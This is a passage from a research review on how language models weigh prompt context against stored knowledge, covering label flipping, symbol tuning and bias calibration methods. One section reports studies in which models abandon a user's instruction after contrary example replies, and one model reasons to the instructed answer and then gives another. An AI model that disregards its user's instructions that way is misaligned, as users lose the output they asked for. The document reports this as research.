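| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning cut the rate by 41 to 50 points for a single sentence. For a passage, it cut the rate by 12 points in Qwen and by 3 points or less in the other models.

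Besides being coherent, the passages repeated the false answer several times and ended with a question and the start of an answer. The single sentence was followed by a repeat of itself without the last word, which the model had to fill in. Fouilhé and colleagues had found that repetition and question-and-answer form can both make a model more likely to follow a false claim, so coherence may account for only part of the difference.

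Tuned models also resisted false statements in a broader study. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed false beliefs in 19 ways and analysed 16 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They asked two yes/no questions about each fact, one naming the true answer and one the false answer, and kept only facts for which the model answered both correctly when it had not been shown the false statement. Their rate excludes inconsistent responses, so it is the complement of the memorisation ratio.

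Most base models followed the false statements at least as often as their tuned versions did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with a rate 18.1 per cent higher after tuning. Du and colleagues suggest that tuning lowers the rate because it makes models attend more to instructions in the prompt. This explanation fits the result poorly, since attending more to the prompt would normally make a model more likely to follow a false statement in it.

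*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that added context did less harm to tuned models. On a set of factual questions, the context lowered accuracy by 25.5, 31.9 and 13.5 per cent in base models from three families, and by 15.3, 9.5 and 4.5 per cent in their tuned versions. On opinion questions, tuning made some models' answers more consistent and others' less consistent.

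### Memory heads and context heads

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that tuning had changed. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a prompt gives Tokyo as the capital of Russia, some heads, called context heads, raise the score of "Tokyo", while others, called memory heads, raise the score of "Moscow".

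To find the important heads, the team measured how much a small change in each head's output would shift the gap between the two answers' scores. They then listed the top heads in the base and tuned versions of each model, and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlaps were 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, all far above chance. Qwen's figure is right at the threshold the team had set in advance for a high overlap.

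The overlap does not establish that the heads cause the answers, so the team tested this with an ablation, which disables parts of a model to see what changes. They replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their average outputs, which removes any information specific to the prompt from them. In base Gemma, the context-following rate for single sentences fell by 83 points, from 87 to about 4 per cent. It fell by 41 points in base Qwen and 31 in base Llama. The rates in the tuned versions started lower and fell by 34, 12 and 10 points respectively. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the model changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

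Disabling memory heads had the opposite effect, raising the rate by 4 to 25 points. In Llama, disabling some random sets of heads raised it at least as much, so the evidence for its memory heads is weaker.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly reweights the heads that already resolved these conflicts and does not build a new mechanism. The connections between heads overlapped less than the heads themselves, at 0.39 to 0.61. The tests also do not show whether tuning changed these heads directly or the earlier layers that feed into them. If they are right, a tool that steers a base model by adjusting its heads should also work on the tuned version, but a developer would still need to check.

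*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) disputes that "memory heads" and "context heads" have fixed roles. The same head can lower the probability of the context's answer in one prompt and raise it in another. In the base model Gemma-2b, the study took the four heads whose removal most raised that probability after a single false sentence. After a coherent passage, removing two of those four lowered it instead, by 0.17 and 0.13.

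Li and colleagues also found that individually useful changes to heads can partly cancel out when combined. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, the average probability of the true answer was 0.03. Disabling the best single head raised it to 0.12, and disabling the best three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Pandere and colleagues measured similar overlaps between base and tuned models for sentences and for passages, but that does not mean each head has the same function in both.

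Context use also depends on more than a few attention heads. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the part of a model's internal state that has almost no direct effect on next-token scores. When they shuffled this part between token positions in four layers of Qwen3-8B, the model favoured the passage's answer in 22 per cent of cases, down from 88 per cent, on passages with substituted names. Its accuracy on questions without a passage hardly changed. The drop in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much smaller, from 83 to 65 per cent.

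### Why the large models of 2026 behave differently

The tuned models in Pandere and colleagues' test followed a single false sentence 22 to 37 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata, though, found rates of 85 to 99 per cent for large commercial and open models, which are also instruction-tuned. The two studies differ in model size, facts tested and prompt format.

Size alone is an unlikely explanation. Du and colleagues found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false statements less often, possibly because they had stored the facts more firmly. The tuned Qwen3 models followed false statements often at every size. None of these models had more than about 30 billion weights, so the trend could reverse in much larger ones, but there is no evidence that it does.

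The popularity of the facts explains a little more, though it had little effect on most of the models when the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. Pandere and colleagues asked mostly about the sports that athletes play, along with official languages, headquarters and capitals. Jeripity Venkata's questions included many obscure facts and some that the models could not answer closed-book.

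The form of the prompt is the most promising explanation. Pandere and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without a chat template or a question, whereas Jeripity Venkata asked questions. Fouilhé and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B show that such a change can have a large effect. The missing question probably matters more than the missing template, because Wang and colleagues found that removing the template made tuned models better at using the prompt.

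But the form of the prompt cannot explain everything, since Du and colleagues asked questions and still found that tuning usually lowered the rate. The large models were also tuned differently and probably far more extensively, and their developers mostly do not describe how. Rerunning Pandere and colleagues' 764 shared prompts as chat questions, on both the small models and the large ones, would show how much the form matters.

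### Is rejecting a false sentence a fault?

Pandere and colleagues regard the tuned models' resistance as good judgement, because the sentences were false and came with no evidence. A base model that completes the second sentence with "Tokyo" is continuing the text in the most consistent way, which shows neither better judgement nor greater obedience.

However, the test contained only false sentences, so it cannot show whether a model recognises falsehoods or discounts all short statements. Suppose two models each accept 30 per cent of false sentences, but one accepts 30 per cent of true corrections to its outdated facts and the other accepts 90 per cent. Only the second relies on context in anything like a calibrated way. To tell them apart, a tester would also need true one-line updates, such as "Luis Ortega runs Halden Motors" for a model that remembers Anna Berg in that job.

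The results for passages suggest that the tuned models respond more to how a claim is presented than to whether it is true. They rejected most false claims stated in a single sentence but accepted 88 to 99 per cent of the same claims in fluent passages. This gives little protection against someone who presents a false claim in a well-written paragraph. A small tuned model might also ignore a correct one-line update, so a user would do better to paste the whole news item about Ortega than a one-sentence summary.

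Some sensitivity to how a claim is presented is reasonable. In Du and colleagues' test, models were less likely to accept a claim introduced with "might" or attributed to someone's brother, and more likely to accept one attributed to an authority. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and claims phrased as if for a child were also unusually persuasive, though neither phrasing adds evidence.

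The brother's claim also shows a limit of Zhou and colleagues' "Bob said" template, which worked when the question asked for Bob's opinion. If a user attributes a passage to Bob but asks what is true, the attribution may make the model less likely to follow the passage.

A model is clearly at fault for rejecting the context when the user has specified how to use it. A request for a phrase ending in "heavy" contains no factual claim to dispute, so a model that writes "fonder" has failed to follow the instruction. A model also fails if it gives its remembered answer after being told to use only the passage. Goyal and colleagues found declines in both cases, so good judgement about when to reject the context cannot explain all of the decline.

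### Partly tuned models

If tuning helps with some abilities and harms others, a model partway between the base and tuned versions might do better than either. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, made such models without any training, by blending the two sets of weights:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. The team tried nine values of $\lambda$ on 18 open models, using 21 language tasks with demonstrations in the prompt. The tasks included classification, picking out names and answering questions from a passage.

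All 18 models scored best with $\lambda$ below 1, most often at 5/8. For half of them, the base model beat the tuned one. The best blend usually beat both, but by 2.5 points at most. İrsoy and colleagues chose each blend using the same scores they report, so some of the smallest gains may be due to chance.

The blends were worse than the tuned models at open-ended requests. When GPT-4o judged responses against those of an earlier GPT-4 model, the best blends won between 0.9 and 16.6 percentage points less often than the tuned models. A less extreme blend often avoided most of that loss. For Llama-2 70B, the blend with $\lambda = 5/8$ scored 5.9 per cent higher than the tuned model on tasks with demonstrations, while its share of wins fell by no more than 1 per cent.

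These tasks were not designed to contradict what the model already knows, and some of the tuned models' losses may come from wordy replies to tasks that need a short, exact answer. The blends show that full-strength tuning can make a model worse at learning from demonstrations, but not that it makes the model rely on its memory over the prompt. Wei and colleagues test that more directly with flipped labels.

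## What examples in the prompt teach

Demonstrations can show a model which familiar task the user wants, or they can teach it a new rule linking inputs to answers. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning". If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", a model that can already sort reviews this way only has to recognise the task. If the labels are words such as "foo" and "bar", it also has to learn what each one means.

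### Random labels

Demonstrations help a model even when their labels are random, which suggests that they don't mainly teach a rule. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the permitted answers. They tested six models, including the base version of GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Scores were 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, but still much higher than with no demonstrations.

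Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. With only inputs or only labels, models did about as poorly as with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the permitted answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. They argued that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt in the strict sense of learning.

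*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that these averages hide large differences. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was up to 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Wrong labels are a harsher test than random ones, which are right about half the time when there are two options. But across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 15 points when half were wrong. Labels mattered least on datasets where the model was barely better than guessing, and including these lowers the average effect.

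Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) add in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that random labels do more harm as the number of demonstrations grows. Min's team had mostly used 16. Kossen and colleagues also measured the probability a model gave to the correct label. If the model had been doing better than guessing, random labels nearly always lowered this probability, even when accuracy hardly changed.

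Their best evidence for task learning comes from private messages between two of the researchers. The models had to identify which researcher wrote each message, something they could not have learned from their training text. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than chance.

Pan and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to model size. They compared correct labels, random labels and arbitrary ones such as numbers, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT base models. With random labels, even small models scored above chance, but accuracy did not improve with model size or more demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, accuracy improved with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Most of the models in Min's study had 13 billion weights or fewer, so they could recognise tasks but were poor at learning new ones.

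The two abilities are hard to separate completely. A model might recognise that a prompt is about sentiment and then only need to learn that "1" stands for "positive".

### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues put recognition and learning in conflict by flipping the labels. Here is how two reviews would appear in each version of their test:

| Version | "A warm, funny film" | "A joyless, overlong film" |
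|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | positive | negative |
| Flipped | negative | positive |
| Meaningless | foo | bar |

When the labels in the prompt were flipped, answers were still scored against the true labels, so a model that had learned the flipped rule would score below 50 per cent. Text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with ordinary labels to 22.5 per cent with all labels flipped. It had learned the flipped rule, but imperfectly, since reversing all its earlier answers would have given 9.7 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so they had stopped using the ordinary rule without adopting the flipped one.

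PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, but that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never went below chance. The tuned models did better with meaningless labels. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly matched PaLM-62B, which is almost eight times its size. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning what a meaningless label stood for, but worse at overriding a label's existing meaning.

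Text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned, yet it followed flipped labels better than any PaLM model. So a tuned model can have this ability, but the result doesn't show whether tuning strengthened or weakened it. To find out, we would need to compare the model with its base model, code-davinci-002, which may have followed flipped labels even better. Text-davinci-002's tuning also differed from Flan-PaLM's, which included many classification tasks with ordinary label names.

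Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the meaning of a label. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on base and chat models and also found that flipped labels swayed larger models more. Kossen and colleagues argue that small models can override a label's meaning too, at least partly. When they fit as many examples as possible into the prompt, models followed flipped labels better than chance. But their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing that gap. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples.

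### Symbol tuning

One explanation for Flan-PaLM's weakness is that its training rarely required it to use demonstrations. If the instruction is to classify a review as positive or negative, the model can do so without using the examples. Goyal and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why tuned models come to rely less on passages.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed that shortcut. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets with the instructions deleted and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of characters. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per label, and the model could work out the task only from those. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on 11 tasks that were in neither round of training, before and after symbol tuning.

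| Model | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Meaningless labels, with instruction | Meaningless labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The smallest model got worse at ordinary tasks, possibly because the training overwrote some of what it knew about labels. But all three models improved at working out rules for editing lists of numbers, such as removing the last item, though the training had contained no such problems.

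Symbol tuning raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points. The researchers flipped the answer key as well, so a score above 50 per cent means that the model followed the flipped rule. The symbol-tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM models or slightly better, so the researchers say that symbol tuning restored the ability that instruction tuning had weakened. But the models' average accuracy was still close to chance, and they clearly followed the flipped rule on only some of the datasets.

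### Flipped labels in newer models

Small open models still have trouble with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. With eight correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of film-review sentences correctly. With eight flipped demonstrations it scored 47.4 per cent, so it no longer applied the old rule reliably but followed the new one only about half the time.

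Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size, citing an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are evidence for the conclusion, but each prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment, which contradicted the flipped examples and made it harder for them to have an effect. Accuracy on sentiment was also still falling as examples were added. It dropped by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, whereas Wei's team had used 32 examples in total.

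Whether a model can learn flipped labels from examples also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion weights can do so when the answer depends on text in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that examples alone worked badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, and that further training on the task worked much better. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for models that also take images, tested with up to 32 examples and at sizes up to 235 billion weights.

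### Categories missing from the examples

A model may treat the labels in its demonstrations as the full list of possible answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) had six small base models label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models identified at most 12 per cent of the dogs. Qwen3-8B identified 42 per cent of the dogs when one of the eight labels was "dog", and none when all eight were "cat".

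Liu also used five nonsense words as labels. The models then gave those words a combined probability of 42 to 67 per cent and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Instruction-tuned models had the same problem when given plain text. A chat template greatly reduced it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families.

Rare categories are especially likely to be missing from a short list of examples. In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) asked two instruction-tuned models, each with 7 billion weights, to generate credit card transactions resembling those in a real dataset, where 0.58 per cent were fraudulent. With 0, 1, 5 or 10 real records as examples, neither model produced any fraudulent transactions in 10,000, compared with about 58 expected at the real rate.

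The models also failed to reproduce the mix of cardholders' occupations. The researchers measured the mismatch by total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares of occupation $x$ in the invented and the real data. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With ten examples it was 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 for Mistral-7B. Pelusi and colleagues call this categorical prior lock-in, meaning that the model keeps to the categories that were common in its training, whatever the examples show. They argue that only changing the weights can fix it.

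The experiment does not establish that, because ten records contain too little information. The dataset has 494 occupations, and the most common one accounts for 0.75 per cent of the records, so ten examples can cover at most 7.5 per cent of the real mix. A model that used only those occupations would have a distance of at least 0.925, which means even perfect copying would look like lock-in. The paper does not state whether any of the example records was fraudulent, and ten records drawn at random would include a fraudulent one only about 6 per cent of the time.

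The results for gender are better evidence that examples can mislead. The distance from the real gender mix rose from 0.13 with no examples to 0.44 with ten for Qwen2.5-7B, and from almost 0 to 0.30 for Mistral-7B. A handful of records can easily have a lopsided mix, and the models may have copied it.

Training on the real data helped Qwen2.5-7B with occupations, but the model still produced only 14 fraudulent records in 10,000 after training on half the dataset. Mistral-7B, trained on the same half, produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts. A user who needs rare cases could ask for fraudulent and ordinary records separately and mix them in the right proportion.

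### Prompts with very many demonstrations

Current models can take in hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt, an approach called many-shot prompting. Whether this helps depends on what the model can already do. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) tested 250 to 400 demonstrations on mathematics and science questions. The models did worse than with a few demonstrations, partly because they made more formatting errors. The paper recommends many-shot prompts for specialised tasks rather than for general ones that models have already learned well. On the general tasks, condensing the examples into short notes worked better than including them all.

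*Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that Gemini models' accuracy on algebra problems levelled off at about 10 examples and mostly declined beyond 50. Prompt length may be part of the reason. In one test in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with much longer ones, retrieved for each question, cut accuracy from 68.1 to 26.5 per cent. Using fewer of the longer examples, so that the prompt was as short as before, brought accuracy back to about 68 per cent.

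Studies disagree on whether worked solutions in the prompt help reasoning models. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that adding many worked solutions mainly helped models trained to reason at length and gave unstable results in others. But in *From Harm to Help* (2025), worked solutions made reasoning models less accurate on competition mathematics and hard science questions, and adding more lowered accuracy further. The two studies used different numbers of examples, so anyone using a reasoning model should test the prompt with and without worked solutions.

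It is also unclear whether hundreds of flipped labels would work when eight do not. Liu describes a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar describes the same study as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds. Both descriptions could be accurate if the outcome depends on model size.

### When examples contradict an instruction

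Examples can also lead a model to ignore its instructions. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction and then filled the conversation with replies that broke it. In one test, the user asked for the answer "USA" to every question, but the researchers had written "EU" as every earlier reply. After 1 to 50 such replies, the model had to answer a new question. The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, in per cent, averaged over all conversation lengths. "Fixed phrase" covers tests like the one above, and "full reply" covers tasks such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French.

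| Model | Fixed phrase | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |
| Average of all 13 | 27 | 43 |

After only three contrary replies, seven of the 13 models were following a fixed-phrase instruction half the time or less. Models followed instructions more often when the contrary examples were full replies, apparently because those replies varied. In a follow-up with three models, one-word answers gave results like the fixed phrases even though the task required reading the question, while varied sentences unrelated to the question gave results like the full replies.

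Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. In a direct comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17 to 64 per cent for fixed phrases and from 57 to 92 per cent for full replies. But Hermes-4 70B sometimes reasoned its way to the instructed answer and then gave the other one.

The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87 per cent of the time when told to state something true or to express a love of being helpful, and 6 per cent of the time when told to state the opposite.

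A few replies can override an instruction, even though eight flipped labels could not teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a new rule. Repeating "EU" only requires copying, whereas following flipped labels requires the model to judge each review and then reverse its verdict. The conversation is also ambiguous. The user kept asking questions without objecting to the earlier replies, so a model could reasonably infer that they were acceptable.

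### Whether to give examples or state the rule

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models examples with stating the rule. It changed the rules of simple arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication or by adding a constant to every result. The models saw worked examples, an explanation of the new rule, both, or neither. With neither, most scored about 20 per cent, because the ordinary answer was sometimes still right. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

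| Model | Rule only | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.5 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.7 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.1 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 39.7 |

For every model here except GPT-5, a short explanation helped more than 512 examples did. GPT-5 learned well from examples alone but did best with both examples and an explanation. With few examples, the models often erred by giving the ordinary answer, but as the number of examples grew, more of their errors came from misapplying the new rule.

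A user who can describe the rule should therefore state it, then add a few examples that agree with it. Examples matter more when the rule is hard to describe, as with the writing styles in Kossen's private messages, or when they are mainly needed to show a format. The examples should include every category at least once, and the instruction should list all the permitted answers in case the examples leave one out.

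It is also better not to give a familiar label a new meaning. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than familiar labels with their meanings swapped. If a company's records use "positive" for a customer complaint, the prompt can use "A" and "B" instead, and ordinary software can convert the answer to the company's label afterwards.

When a rule changes, the user should replace the old examples as well as the instruction, because a model may keep copying the old examples. If some of them have to stay, the new ones should come last. When Kossen and colleagues switched the labelling rule partway through a prompt, the models favoured whichever rule was closer to the question.

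## Correcting a bias towards particular answers

The demonstrations in a prompt can make a model favour one answer before it has read the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 93.4 per cent, depending only on the order of the four reviews.

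Label-bias correction rescales the answer probabilities to remove such a preference, so the user needs to see the probability of each permitted answer.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that occurs most often in the demonstrations. When the prompt had only one demonstration, GPT-3 often repeated that demonstration's label. On a test of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, its accuracy fell from 36.0 per cent with no demonstrations to 25.9 per cent with one. The bias also affects answers to factual questions. After four solved examples, 50.2 per cent of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7 per cent of the time.

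Recency bias is a preference for answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative, so the last label had more effect than the majority label.

Common-token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the training text. It comes from the weights, so it exists even without demonstrations. In the encyclopedia test, all 14 topics were equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The model tended to predict a topic more often if its name was more frequent in ordinary text (a correlation of 0.67).

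Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect is usually a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt for sorting reviews, GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability so often that it misclassified many negative reviews. Raising the cut-off for "positive" from a probability of 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94 per cent, because the probabilities already separated most good reviews from bad ones.

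### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates it without any:

1. Keep the instruction and demonstrations, but put "N/A" where the input would go.
2. Record the probability of each permitted answer, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
3. Run the real input with the same prompt, and divide each answer's probability by the one recorded for "N/A".
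4. Rescale the results to add up to 1, and choose the largest.

If $D$ is the instruction and demonstrations, $x$ the input and $y$ a permitted answer, the corrected probability is

$$\hat p(y \mid x, D) = \frac{p(y \mid x, D)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{N/A}, D)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, D)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{N/A}, D)}.$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when the input is the empty placeholder "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the placeholder's yields 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from "positive" to "negative" because "positive" was less likely with the review than with the placeholder. With two permitted answers, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

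The corrected 0.61 does not mean that the answer has a 61 per cent chance of being right. The correction does not make a model's confidence trustworthy, and Zhao and colleagues state that they have a different goal. If the model assigns 0.5 to each answer for "N/A", the correction changes nothing, so a model that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer 0.99 remains just as overconfident. Detecting this overconfidence requires questions with known answers and a measure such as expected calibration error.

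Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy by as much as 37.7 percentage points, from 22.0 to 59.7 per cent, when the 175-billion-parameter model took the encyclopedia test with no demonstrations. It made little difference where the model already did well. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, the same model scored 95.6 per cent without calibration and 95.3 per cent with it.

The choice of empty input also affects how well the correction works. In a film-review test with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without correction, 74.2 with "N/A", 69.1 with the word "the" and 79.3 with a string of random letters. For their main results, the team averaged the probabilities from "N/A", a blank and a placeholder for a missing word, and this method reached 79.0 per cent in the same test.

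### When "N/A" is not neutral

An input with no content can still make one answer more likely. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" on sentiment tasks pushed its answers towards "positive". Presumably GPT-J treated "N/A" as slightly negative, so dividing by the answer probabilities for "N/A" overcorrected.

The subject matter of the inputs can add a bias that testing with "N/A" does not reveal. In a task of detecting hate speech in tweets, GPT-J favored neither "hate" nor "neutral" after random English words. After random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two categories were almost equally common in the data. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias.

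Their correction, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with nonsense made from the user's own data. It draws random words from the unlabelled inputs, strings them together to the length of an average input, and records the answer probabilities. After 20 such strings $r_1, \dots, r_{20}$, it averages the results,

$$\bar p(y \mid D) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p(y \mid r_j, D),$$

and divides each real input's probabilities by that average. The scrambled text keeps the vocabulary of the domain but loses most of the meaning.

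Fei and colleagues report that their correction raised macro-F1, a score that gives every category equal weight, by an average of 20 per cent for GPT-J and 18 per cent for GPT-3. The gains were largest where domain-label bias was strong. On three sets of tweets, with eight demonstrations, GPT-J scored 50.8 uncorrected, 48.4 with the "N/A" correction and 64.2 with theirs.

Both methods can fail when an input has two parts. In one test, the model must judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards saying yes. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that correcting with "N/A" cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this test from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent, while correcting with random words from the data cut it to 65.6 per cent.

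Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs. It runs the prompt on a batch of $M$ real, unlabelled inputs and averages the logarithm of each answer's probability. It then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each input and chooses

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_y \Big[\log p(y \mid x_i, D) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(y \mid x_j, D)\Big].$$

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on 13 classification tasks with one demonstration for each category.

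| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual ("N/A") | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context (random words) | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch (real inputs) | 74.4 | 81.1 |

About 10 unlabelled inputs gave most of the benefit. The method needs no extra runs of the model, since it reuses the probabilities from inputs the user wanted to classify anyway. But it lowered accuracy on some tasks, with PaLM 2-L losing about three points on each of two tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

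### What batch calibration assumes

Batch calibration treats any difference between the answers' average scores as bias. That is reasonable only if the correct answers in the batch are roughly balanced.

Suppose an unbiased model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for most good reviews and 0.1 for bad ones, and 90 of the 100 reviews in a batch are good. The average score for "positive" will be much higher than for "negative" because most of the reviews are good. Subtracting the averages raises the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to about 0.85, so a mildly favourable review with a probability of 0.8 would be classified as negative.

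The "N/A" method has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the model should not favour any answer when the input is empty. If one machine in a thousand is faulty, "no fault" is a sensible guess even without any input.

A small labelled sample helps correct the bias. Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to set the strength of the batch correction, and this added one point on average. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) estimate the averages from about 100 questions chosen so that every answer is correct equally often. This prevents an uneven mix of correct answers from being mistaken for a bias.

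### When the demonstrations change with every input

Some systems retrieve different demonstrations for each input, usually the labelled cases most similar to it. The bias then changes with the demonstrations, so one fixed correction no longer fits. Re-estimating the bias with Zhao and colleagues' three empty inputs would add three runs of the model per question.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the changing bias from the probabilities the model assigns to the demonstrations' labels. Before the model reaches a demonstration's label, it assigns a probability to each possible label. The surprise of the actual label is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. The more surprising a label was, the more it tended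 to shift the model's later preference towards that label.

A small separate network, trained on labelled data, converts the sequence of surprises into an adjustment for each answer. Over eight datasets, with three retrieved demonstrations, the adjustment raised accuracy from 74.1 to 78.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4 to 81.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration reached 76.5 and 78.8 respectively. Using empty inputs to correct every question lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 72.8.

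Tan and colleagues also found that the Qwen models tended to move away from labels they had just seen, which is the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. The last demonstration therefore doesn't always pull the answer towards its own label.

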